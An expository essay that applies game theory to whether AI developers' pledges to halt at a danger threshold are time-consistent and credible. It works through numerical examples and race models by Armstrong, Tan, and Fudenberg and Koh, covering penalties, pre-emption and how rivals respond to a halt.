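# Time-consistency of commitments to halt at a danger threshold

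## What makes a promise to stop time-consistent

A halt pledge is a promise to stop an activity if it reaches a stated level of danger or capability, called the threshold. A drilling company might promise to stop pumping if earth tremors pass a certain magnitude, and several AI developers have promised to pause work on a model that shows certain dangerous abilities. The pledger gives up little by making the promise, but stopping at the threshold means giving up something valuable. By then, the people who relied on the promise have often already given the pledger what it wanted from them. The promise is time-consistent if the pledger would still choose to stop at that point.

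Economists call a plan time-consistent if its maker still prefers to carry it out when the time comes, provided that nothing unforeseen has come to light in between. A pledge is credible if others have reason to believe the pledger will keep it when it falls due. A pledger who would certainly stop but has no way of showing it therefore has a time-consistent plan with very little credibility.

The tools for judging such promises come from economics and game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists developed them between the 1950s and the 1970s to study problems such as household saving, haggling over house prices, and inflation. They apply to halt pledges with little change, and a small numerical example shows most of how they work.

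### A pledge worth 75 that ends at 70

Suppose a company announces that it will halt an activity at a certain threshold. Other people then decide whether to believe it. If they do, they might grant it a permit or lend it money on good terms. Later the activity reaches the threshold, and the company either halts or goes on.

All values here are to the company, in arbitrary units. Halting at the threshold is worth 40. Continuing yields 100 with probability 0.9 and a disaster worth −200 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. If others believed the pledge beforehand, the company has already gained another 35, which it keeps whether or not it halts.

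| | The company halts | The company goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Others believe the pledge | 75 | 105 |
| Others do not believe it | 40 | 70 |

The others want to judge correctly whether a company will stop, because trusting it benefits them if it does and harms them if it does not.

At the start, the pledge looks attractive and may be sincere, because the company prefers the 75 it gets by winning trust and then halting to the 70 it gets by continuing without trust. Backward induction shows whether it can get the 75. One works out what the player would choose at the last decision in the game, treats that choice as settled, and then moves back to the decision before it.

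The last decision comes at the threshold, where the company gets 75 for halting and 105 for going on if the others believed its pledge, or 40 and 70 if they did not. Going on is better by 30 either way, because the company keeps the 35 it gains from being believed whether or not it halts. The others can work this out too, so they do not believe the pledge. Announcing it therefore makes no difference, and the company ends up with 70, as it would have if it had said nothing.

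Because the company is free to choose at the threshold, it gets 70 instead of 75, and everyone else loses the benefit of a halt. The company can't get the tempting 105, because that would require other people to make a mistake they have no reason to make.

### Points that nobody expects to reach

The part of the game that begins at the threshold is a subgame. A subgame starts at a single decision, where the player about to move knows everything that has happened, and includes everything that can follow. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies, one complete plan of action for each player, in which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points the players never reach. In the example, the others disbelieve the pledge and the company continues at the threshold whatever they have done. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium because neither side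 can do better by deviating at any point. Backward induction is the usual way to find such an equilibrium when the game has a fixed end and the players move in turn and see every earlier move.

This test is stricter than the older test of Nash equilibrium because it also applies at points that are never reached. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a prediction in which each player's strategy maximises that player's own expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for everyone else. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) mentions a driver who threatens to bump any car that does not yield the right of way. If the other driver yields, the threat never has to be carried out, so planning to bump is as good as any other plan and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But if the game restarts from the point where the other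 driver has failed to yield, the first driver would rather brake than wreck two cars, so the threat fails the stricter test.

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, introduced that stricter test in 1965, in a two-part paper whose title Henderson translates as "An oligopoly model with demand inertia". His *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) explains that the test was meant to exclude equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in subgames that the players do not reach. Selten had originally called the concept "perfect", but by 1975 he thought it left some difficulties about unreached parts of a game unsolved. He proposed a more demanding concept, which he called "perfect", and renamed the old one "subgame perfect". The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* explains less technically that some Nash equilibria rest on empty threats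 or promises, which the player who made them would have no interest in carrying out if the occasion arose.

The difference between the two tests matters in practice for halt pledges because a pledger often names a threshold that all parties expect never to reach. Nash's test then places no restriction on what the pledger would do there, so almost any promise passes. Subgame perfection tests what the pledger would do at the threshold, however unlikely anyone thinks it is to be reached. In the worked example, the activity is sure to reach the threshold, and the arrangement in which the others trust and the company halts fails even Nash's test, because the company would gain 30 by changing its plan.

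Myerson traces Selten's interest in the problem to Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), whose second chapter is the essay on bargaining. Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups of players could gain by cooperating, and assumed that players could make binding agreements. Those who did study players acting separately usually reduced a game to one simultaneous choice of complete plans, which, as Myerson points out, tends to hide questions of timing. In Schelling's examples, the outcome depended on timing and on who could commit first.

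### Penalties and probabilities

A penalty for breaking the pledge could make the company halt. Let F be the penalty the company expects, which is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Continuing at the threshold is then worth 70 − F instead of 70, so halting, which is worth 40, is better whenever F is above 30. A fine of 100 is too weak if the chance of paying it is one in four, since F is then 25, but a chance of one in three raises F to about 33, which is enough. The others can work this out too, so when F is above 30 they believe the pledge, and the company halts and collects 75.

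The pledge to stop is credible only if the expected fine for breaking it exceeds 30, the amount the company would gain by continuing past the threshold. With such a fine in place, the company stops and never pays it. But having the penalty makes the company only 5 better off, so if setting it up costs more than 5, the company will choose not to, and the pledge will not be credible.

Schelling illustrates the logic with a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more could gain him at most $4,000 over walking away, so the forfeit would leave him worse off, and a seller who knows of the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. As Schelling puts it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He also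 noted that the seller could try to undo the commitment by finding the third party and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

Schelling treated promises separately from threats, and a halt pledge is a promise. He argued that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. His example is the right to be sued, which company law textbooks list among a corporation's privileges. A firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow or to sign a contract. A threat that works never has to be carried out, because the other party gives way, but a promise that works may well have to be kept. Once the activity reaches the threshold, a company that keeps its pledge gives up 70 for 40.

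In *Credible Commitments*, Slantchev (2014) writes that a party can gain credibility by changing future payoffs, as a penalty does, or by limiting its own freedom of action. Both are commitment devices, which either penalize breaking a pledge or make breaking it impossible.

The company might also halt without any device if the danger were greater. If q is the probability of disaster, going on is worth 100 × (1 − q) − 200 × q = 100 − 300q, which is less than the 40 from stopping when q is above 0.2. The company then stops because stopping is better for it when the time comes. By pledging to stop, it only tells others what it would have done anyway. Schelling similarly sees a threat to fight back if attacked as just a way of communicating one's own incentives.

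The two conditions can be written as one: halting is credible when the penalty F is greater than 60 − 300q, where q is the chance of disaster. The penalty must therefore exceed 30 when the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, but only 15 when it is 15 per cent.

When q is low enough, the company would not want to be bound in the first place. Keeping a pledge brings it 75 in all, while going on without trust brings 100 − 300q, which is larger when q is below one in twelve, about 8 per cent. In this example, therefore, the problem of time-consistency arises only when q is between about 8 and 20 per cent. Below that range the company does not want to commit to a halt, and above it the company needs no help in keeping the promise. Within the range, it wants today to be held to a halt that it will later want to escape. The width of the range depends entirely on the value of trust, here 35, and would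 be zero if trust were worth nothing.

A cautious pledger may well set its threshold inside the band, since caution means stopping while the danger is still moderate. But early halts are the kind that the pledger will be tempted to skip.

The figure of 0.2 also depends on the company bearing the whole loss from a disaster. If other people bore half of the 200, continuing would be worth 100 − 200q to the company, and q would have to exceed 0.3 before the company would stop voluntarily.

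### Why foresight does not help

The problem in the example can arise without weak will or short sight, as Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They proved that a government that knows what its policies will do, has a single agreed objective, and at each date picks whatever policy is best from then on will in general miss that objective. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains why this was surprising. Complaints about a government are easy to understand when it is a greedy despot or when citizens want conflicting things, but Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households.

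Their proof needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of the public, and S the objective that everyone shares. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends on the policy that people expect in the second period as well as on current policy. A government that waits until the second period and then does what is best takes x₁ as given. It chooses π₂ so that

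(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, drawn up at the start, satisfies a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect that the later policy had on what people did earlier, because they expected it. It vanishes only if expectations of the later policy don't affect x₁, or if a change in x₁ doesn't affect S. In the company example, π₂ is the choice at the threshold, x₁ is the trust that others extend beforehand, and the bracket corresponds to the 35. At the threshold, the company rightly leaves out that term, because nothing it does then can change whether people trusted it.

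One of the paper's examples is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there, the best thing to do is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. If people were sure that the government would never build the levees, they would stay away. But they know it will build them once there are enough houses, so unless a law forbids building, they move in and the army engineers build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient course is to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would have put less into inventing. The paper's main case is inflation, which lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. A government that chooses its policy afresh each period ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment, because people have learned to expect the inflation.

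Kydland and Prescott call the policy that results from such period-by-period choice "consistent", meaning that it is still the best one available whenever the policymaker looks at it again. Continuing at the threshold is consistent in this sense, and so is building the levees, even though the inconsistent plan has the better result in each case. They insist that the shortfall is "not due to myopia", because the policymaker weighs the entire future at every step. The shortfall arises because no mechanism makes a later policymaker count the effect of its choice on decisions that people made earlier in anticipation of it. Kydland and Prescott proposed choosing among rules instead of actions, and preferring simple rules so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one.

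### Three reasons for not stopping

A company may continue past its threshold because its preferences have changed over time, because it has already benefited from others believing its promise, or because it has learned something new, and these reasons look alike from outside.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) is the classic account of shifting preferences. Strotz showed that a person who draws up the best possible spending plan will generally not follow it later, even if his desires and means turn out as he expected. He supposed that people give less weight to a satisfaction the further off it is, and showed that a person will keep to his plan at every later date only if the weight has the form kᵗ, where t is the distance in time and k is a constant. Each further year of delay then reduces the weight in the same proportion, so someone deciding in 1956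 how to divide his spending between 1957 and 1958 will make the same division when 1957 arrives. Strotz thought that most people are born with a different pattern, one that overvalues whatever is close at hand.

A company that gives less weight to delayed outcomes may abandon a planned halt even when nobody else is involved. Using the company's earlier figures, suppose the danger is 25 per cent, which is above the level at which it ought to stop unaided. Halting pays 40 at once. Going on pays 100 at once but carries a 25 per cent chance of losing 300 later, so its average value is 100 − 75 = 25. Suppose also that the company counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. While the threshold is still some way off, all these amounts are in the future, so the company halves them all and prefers halting by 20 to 12.5. At the threshold, only the possible loss is still in the future.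 Going on now looks worth 100 − 37.5 = 62.5, against 40 for halting, so the company goes on. With these preferences, it would stop only if the danger exceeded 40 per cent. The condition of 0.2 therefore holds only for a company whose relative weights on outcomes don't change as the threshold approaches.

Shefrin (2025) also counts as time-inconsistent people who decide in advance what risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. Experiments on planned stopping have looked for this pattern directly. Strotz saw two sensible responses for people who know they are prone to this. They can precommit, by removing the choice or arranging a penalty for their future selves. If they can't, they can make only plans they will actually follow, which for a halt pledge would mean naming only thresholds at which they would stop anyway.

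The second reason, the banked benefit, doesn't require a change in preferences. In the original example, the company values everything at the threshold exactly as it did on the day of the pledge, but it already has the 35 and can no longer earn it by halting. Patience and self-control might cure Strotz's spendthrift, but they don't help here, because even a perfectly patient company would continue. A large enough penalty would stop it. A penalty would also stop a company whose preferences have shifted, but it would have to outweigh a temptation that has grown.

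Time-inconsistency means coming to prefer something else while knowing only what one had already allowed for, so changing a plan because the facts turned out differently does not show it. Suppose the company makes its pledge believing that the danger at the threshold will be 25 per cent, and careful tests later put it at 2 per cent. Going on is then worth 94, so the company goes on. It has departed from its announcement but has not reversed a preference, because a complete plan would say what to do for each possible test result, and the company would have chosen at the start to go on after a result of 2 per cent. Kydland and Prescott handle uncertainty this way in a footnote, treating each decision as a function of what the decision-maker will be able to observe. Strotz excludes new knowledge by asking about a person whose expectations come true.

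One can check whether the news really accounts for the change by asking what the company would have wanted on the day of the pledge if it had known what the tests would find. If they put the danger at 2 per cent, it would have asked for an exemption, because going on is worth 94 and winning trust and then halting is worth only 75. If they put the danger at 15 per cent, going on is worth 55. At the threshold the company prefers that to the 40 it would get by halting, so it carries on and cites the improved result. On the day of the pledge, knowing the same result, it would have preferred the 75 and wanted to be held to the halt. The information is genuine and did lower the estimated danger, but it would not have led the company to go on if the company had not already won the trust.

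Outsiders can seldom run this check, because they do not know the company's figures, and a company whose preferences have changed has a strong motive to claim that the facts changed instead. Schelling noticed a similar difficulty with threats. A loophole that the other side can see weakens a commitment before anyone uses it, and if a limit is not defined carefully and objectively, both parties will be tempted to agree, when the moment comes, that nobody has crossed it. Strotz, though, thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities was the main reason people do not bind themselves more often, and he did not consider them foolish for giving something up to keep their options open. An escape clause, which releases the pledger in stated circumstances, is an attempt to settle in advance which new information will justify release.

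## The case that the promise would be broken

The company in the earlier example had no competitor. Sceptics about halt pledges argue that if a rival could continue after the company stopped, the company would break even a promise it would have kept without a rival. The reward for continuing is largest near the threshold, because most of the work is done and success is close. A company that halts there may lose that reward to its rival, and the danger it stopped for remains.

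Suppose that both companies have reached the threshold and that a disaster costs each of them 200, whoever causes it. If anyone goes on, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, as before. A company that halts while its rival succeeds is left with a business worth 10. If both go on, each has an even chance of winning the 100, and the loser gets 10. Leaving out the 35 that the company keeps in any case, its expected payoffs are:

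| | The rival halts | The rival goes on |
|---|---|---|
| The company halts | 40 | −11 |
| The company goes on | 70 | 29.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both halted. If the company expects its rival to continue, a penalty must now exceed 40.5 to make it keep its pledge, whereas 30 was enough before.

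Greater danger would not make the company keep its promise either. A company with no rivals would stop voluntarily once the chance of disaster passed 20 per cent. But if a rival will go on regardless, the company does better by going on too. Its advantage over halting is 45 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of disaster, which is positive unless disaster is certain. At 25 per cent, the company expects to lose 8.75 by going on and 42.5 by halting. Governments could reason in the same way. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

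### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

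A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means differences in ability matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. These effects balance when

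s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. A promise of full precautions therefore survives only if μ is at least e × n. With e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams would keep it. Five teams would each settle at 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 60 per cent.

The more the teams know, the more dangerous the race usually becomes. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, so it takes few precautions when the two are close and more when it is well ahead. For e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster:

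| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams can also make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. The weak teams take the risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. Halving it lowers the chance of disaster for the five ignorant teams from 60 per cent to 20.

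*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model that supports the result on the number of competitors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches competent people at every kind of mental work. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

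In the 2013 model, all teams choose their safety levels once and at the same time, so no team can see a rival halt and respond. The model therefore shows why teams reduce their precautions, but not whether one team's halt at a known threshold would lead the others to halt.

### Moving early for fear of being second

Pre-emption means acting earlier than one would like so that nobody else acts first. Economists worked out its logic in the 1980s for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies it to AGI. One player deploys first and becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Their payoffs are

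leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of the prize, S the follower's share of it, π the chance that the system is safe, D each player's loss in a disaster, and I the cost of deploying. Time spent on safety research raises π.

Suppose the prize is always 100 and goes entirely to the leader. Deploying costs 30, and a disaster costs each player 200. Safety research raises π from zero, removing about 18 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If both players wait fifteen years, the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. The leader then expects about 55 and the follower about −10, so if each player has an even chance of leading, waiting is worth about 23 to each.

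But neither player will wait, because deploying slightly before the agreed date brings almost 55 for certain instead of an even chance of 55 or −10. The other player can foresee this and plans to move earlier still. The date keeps getting earlier until leading is no better than following, which happens when πV equals I. In the example, π is then only 30 per cent, less than two years have passed, and both players expect to lose 140. On expected return alone, deployment would not have been worthwhile until after the seventh year.

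The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when the players compare them. If the loss from a disaster were 2,000 instead of 200, the players would still deploy before the end of the second year, although deployment would not become worthwhile until about the seventeenth. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as the possible disaster gets worse. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

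Caution can even speed up the race. A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has an extra incentive to lead, equal to D times the difference between the two chances of safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If D is 200, a developer that rates its own system 90 per cent safe and its rival's 80 per cent safe has an extra incentive of 20 to go first. A company that pledged to halt because it takes the danger seriously may well think its competitors are less safe.

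The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy even if the company halts, so the follower's payoff still includes the risk of disaster. Tan says explicitly that he is studying a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. If halting led the rival to halt as well, the company would be choosing between deploying and avoiding the disaster entirely, and D would count in full.

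### Two firms that stop for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the rival's response part of the game. It starts from remarks at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said they favoured slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

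In the model, two firms advance a technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur, at a rate that depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they continue to earn from what they have built.

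Assume first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as further development raises its profit at a percentage rate above the hazard rate. The ceiling is the level of development at which a firm would stop immediately if its rival had just stopped at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh prove by backward induction that in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, both firms stop at or before the ceiling. A firm that stops at the ceiling knows its rival will stop too, and continuing would bring it only more danger and a stronger rival. Stopping there therefore does not hand the prize to the rival, as sceptics fear it would.

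The fear that the promise would be broken is justified below the ceiling. Two firms cannot both plan to stop at the same point below it, because each would gain by going slightly further after the other stopped. A joint pledge to halt there would therefore not be subgame perfect. In every equilibrium, at least one firm reaches a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point.

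The ceiling depends on how firms compete. In one of the paper's examples, firms with fixed market shares would stop when the hazard reached 0.3 per unit of time. When a technological lead also wins market share, the ceiling can rise to 0.8.

Now suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive. During the detection lag the firm that stopped loses ground, and the hazard continues because its rival is still developing. If the average lag is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though equilibria in which both stop survive alongside it. In the simplest version of the model this happens when the rate at which news arrives is below

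rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which firms discount the future, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and λ the hazard. The values that Fudenberg and Koh use to illustrate it (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1) put the limit at an average lag of fifteen periods. Disaster would strike a continuing race after one period on average, so here even very slow news is enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Firms that discount the future ten times as heavily would need news within one and a half periods.

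If news travels faster than that, the firms will not race forever, but each would still prefer to stop after its rival. Both may therefore keep going past the ceiling for a while. The expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the lag does.

Doubt about the rival's rationality does more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be of a type that never stops. With the same illustrative values and an average lag of two periods, the paper's formulas give three ranges:

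- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above 17 per cent, two rational firms could still race for ever, but the chance of it falls quickly as trust rises. At even odds it is at most about 4 per cent.

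Better monitoring can make a halt harder to sustain. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait to find out before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. When each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, cutting the average lag before it learns whether the rival has stopped to below 2.3 periods eliminates the equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when the lag is below about 0.6 periods.

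Judging by these illustrative numbers, the sceptics' case seems to require either very deep distrust or a smaller reward for stopping. Little trust is needed in this example because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing for ever. This result also depends on the danger ending when development does. If the danger persisted, firms that already lived with a high risk would have less of a future to protect, and Fudenberg and Koh find that a uniformly higher risk would then prolong the race.

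The ceiling depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent, but a firm that pledges to pause until safeguards are ready remains free to resume. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could keep a race going beyond the ceiling, but could also support a halt below it.

### When no later round remains

Such threats work because the game continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but present the reasoning for it as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They intend only the ranking to matter, but the figures help show what repetition changes.

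If the game is played once, both players race. Suppose instead that they play repeatedly, that each values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, and that both race forever after any breach. A player who keeps the agreement gets 3 every round, while one who breaks it gets 4 once and 2 in each later round. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if δ is one half or more, so reasonably patient players can sustain a halt without outside enforcement.

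An absorbing state is a condition that a process cannot leave once it has entered it. Sceptics argue that a decisive lead in AI would be one, because the leader's systems would help it improve faster than anybody could follow. Nobody would then be in a position to punish the breach that produced the lead. Let w be the chance that a breach leads straight to this state, in which the winner gets 4 in every later round and the loser gets nothing. The agreement now holds only if

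δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − w)).

When w is one in four, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.67 for players to keep the agreement. When w is one half, δ would have to be 1, so no player who discounts the future at all will keep it.

The value of w is small far from the threshold and grows as the threshold approaches. Two developers might therefore restrain themselves for years, then break their pledges at the point the pledges were made for. If both know in advance when w will pass one half, the agreement fails even earlier. In the round before that point, both expect to race in the next round whatever happens, so neither has any future restraint to lose by racing now, and both race. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The threat of a lost reputation does not solve this, because that punishment also comes later, and a developer with a decisive lead may no longer need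 anyone's trust.

Sceptics add that a developer could take the decisive step in secret. When a country uses a nuclear weapon, its enemies know within minutes and can retaliate. A developer might secure its lead inside its own data centres before any rival knew that the halt had ended.

### How decisive the lead would be

All of this requires the lead to last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, the losers might eventually catch up. Suppose a breach yields 4 per round for five rounds, after which the rival catches up and both get 2 per round. The agreement then holds if δ is at least 0.87, which requires patience but is possible.

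Pre-emption weakens in the same way when coming second is worth something. If the follower in the earlier example kept a quarter of the prize, the players would deploy after about four and a half years instead of less than two. Both sides can only forecast how long a lead in AI would last, since no developer has yet held a lead of the kind the sceptics describe.

Winning the race may also lead to disaster for the winner. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when this risk changes the game. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player would rather not build alone once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing what the other does.

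The two companies at the start of this section reach that point at 20 per cent. When the chance of disaster is 25 per cent, a company gets 40 by halting alongside its rival and only 25 by going on alone, so it is no longer tempted to exploit the rival's halt. But if the rival goes on, halting is still the worse choice. Awareness of a shared disaster thus removes the temptation to cheat a partner who stops, but not the fear of stopping alone, and Tan's argument depends on that fear.

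The result also depends on how the people in charge value the outcomes. A commenter on the post observes that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who valued winning that highly would accept a much greater risk.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar mixed result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argue that a pause can be in each state's own interest if losing control would be costly enough. But when the cost is lower and the states are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race. When one state is clearly ahead, in some cases the leader prefers to pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. The title of an experimental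 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also suggests that being behind encourages risk-taking. A leader that had promised to pause might therefore keep its promise willingly and still fail to stop the race.

Finally, rivals might act before the lead is complete. If a breach would succeed 60 per cent of the time when unopposed, the agreement cannot be sustained, however patient the parties are. If rivals could detect and block half of the breaches that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success would fall to 30 per cent, and a δ of about 0.71 would be enough to sustain the agreement. But the response can itself be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, because a state that expects its adversary to gain complete domination has a reason to attack first. Even a milder response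 deters a breach only if rivals can detect the breach before the leader is out of reach.

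## The case that rivals facing a shared disaster would stop

A rival that stands to lose everything in the same disaster has its own reasons to slow down, whereas much of the sceptics' case depends on a rival that continues whatever the company does. If the rival can see the company halt, and knows that the company can restart at any moment, it may do best by halting too. The company would then lose very little by stopping first.

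*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when this reasoning holds for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can change its speed at any time, whereas in their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, firms could stop only once and for good.

### A frontier and a safety line

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so half a period at full speed adds half a unit. The frontier is the leading firm's capability.

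The safety line marks how much capability existing safety research and institutions can cope with. It advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change. Firms that pace advance with the line at speed g. A halt pledge is a promise not to go past the line until it moves.

The hazard is zero while the frontier is on or below the line and positive once it is above, and it never falls as the frontier moves further past the line. It depends only on where the frontier is, whether or not anyone is still developing, so pausing above the line does not remove the danger. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and does them no other harm.

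Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B its rival's. Its own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. For a worked example, let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and let the firms discount the future at a rate r = 3. A period is then a long time, because the firms value profit one period away at only 5 per cent of profit today.

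If profit grows at a steady rate x and disaster arrives at a constant hazard λ, the profit stream is worth 1/(r − x + λ) times its initial level. If two firms start level on the line and pace together, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 and they face no hazard, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each. If they race together, their profits grow at α − β = 1 but they face the hazard λ, so racing is worth 1/(2 + λ) to each.

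When the hazard rises with distance, a racing firm faces more and more of it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the line exactly as valuable as it really is. If racing is worth R, the effective hazard is

1/R − (r − α + β).

If the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.41 per unit of distance above the line, and the other numbers are unchanged, racing is worth 0.345 and the effective hazard is 0.9.

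### How much danger it takes

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the present state of the game. Here the state consists of the two firms' capabilities and the position of the safety line. Each firm therefore treats a rival that got ahead by breaking a promise the same as one that got ahead honestly. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole developed the concept in the 1980s to study competition between large firms. It is a hard test for a halt pledge because nobody in such an equilibrium punishes a breach for its own sake. If firms still pace themselves, their restraint doesn't depend on promises.

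Fudenberg and Koh focus on two profiles, meaning complete sets of instructions for both firms. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race up to the line and then advance along it. If they are slightly above the line, they pause until it catches up. A firm that is behind races to draw level, and the leader does whatever is most profitable given that its rival is catching up.

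Their first theorem says which profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium:

- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the racing profile is an equilibrium, and in no Markov perfect equilibrium do level firms on the line pace for ever.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both profiles are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

In the worked example the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows what happens at three constant hazards.

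| Hazard | Chance of disaster in the first period of racing | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.400 | 0.370 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

Each cutoff is a difference in profit growth. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they prefer racing together when this exceeds the hazard. If one firm switches and its rival's path stays the same, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, which is larger because no extra progress by the rival offsets it. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the range of hazards in which both profiles are equilibria is wider the more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profit.

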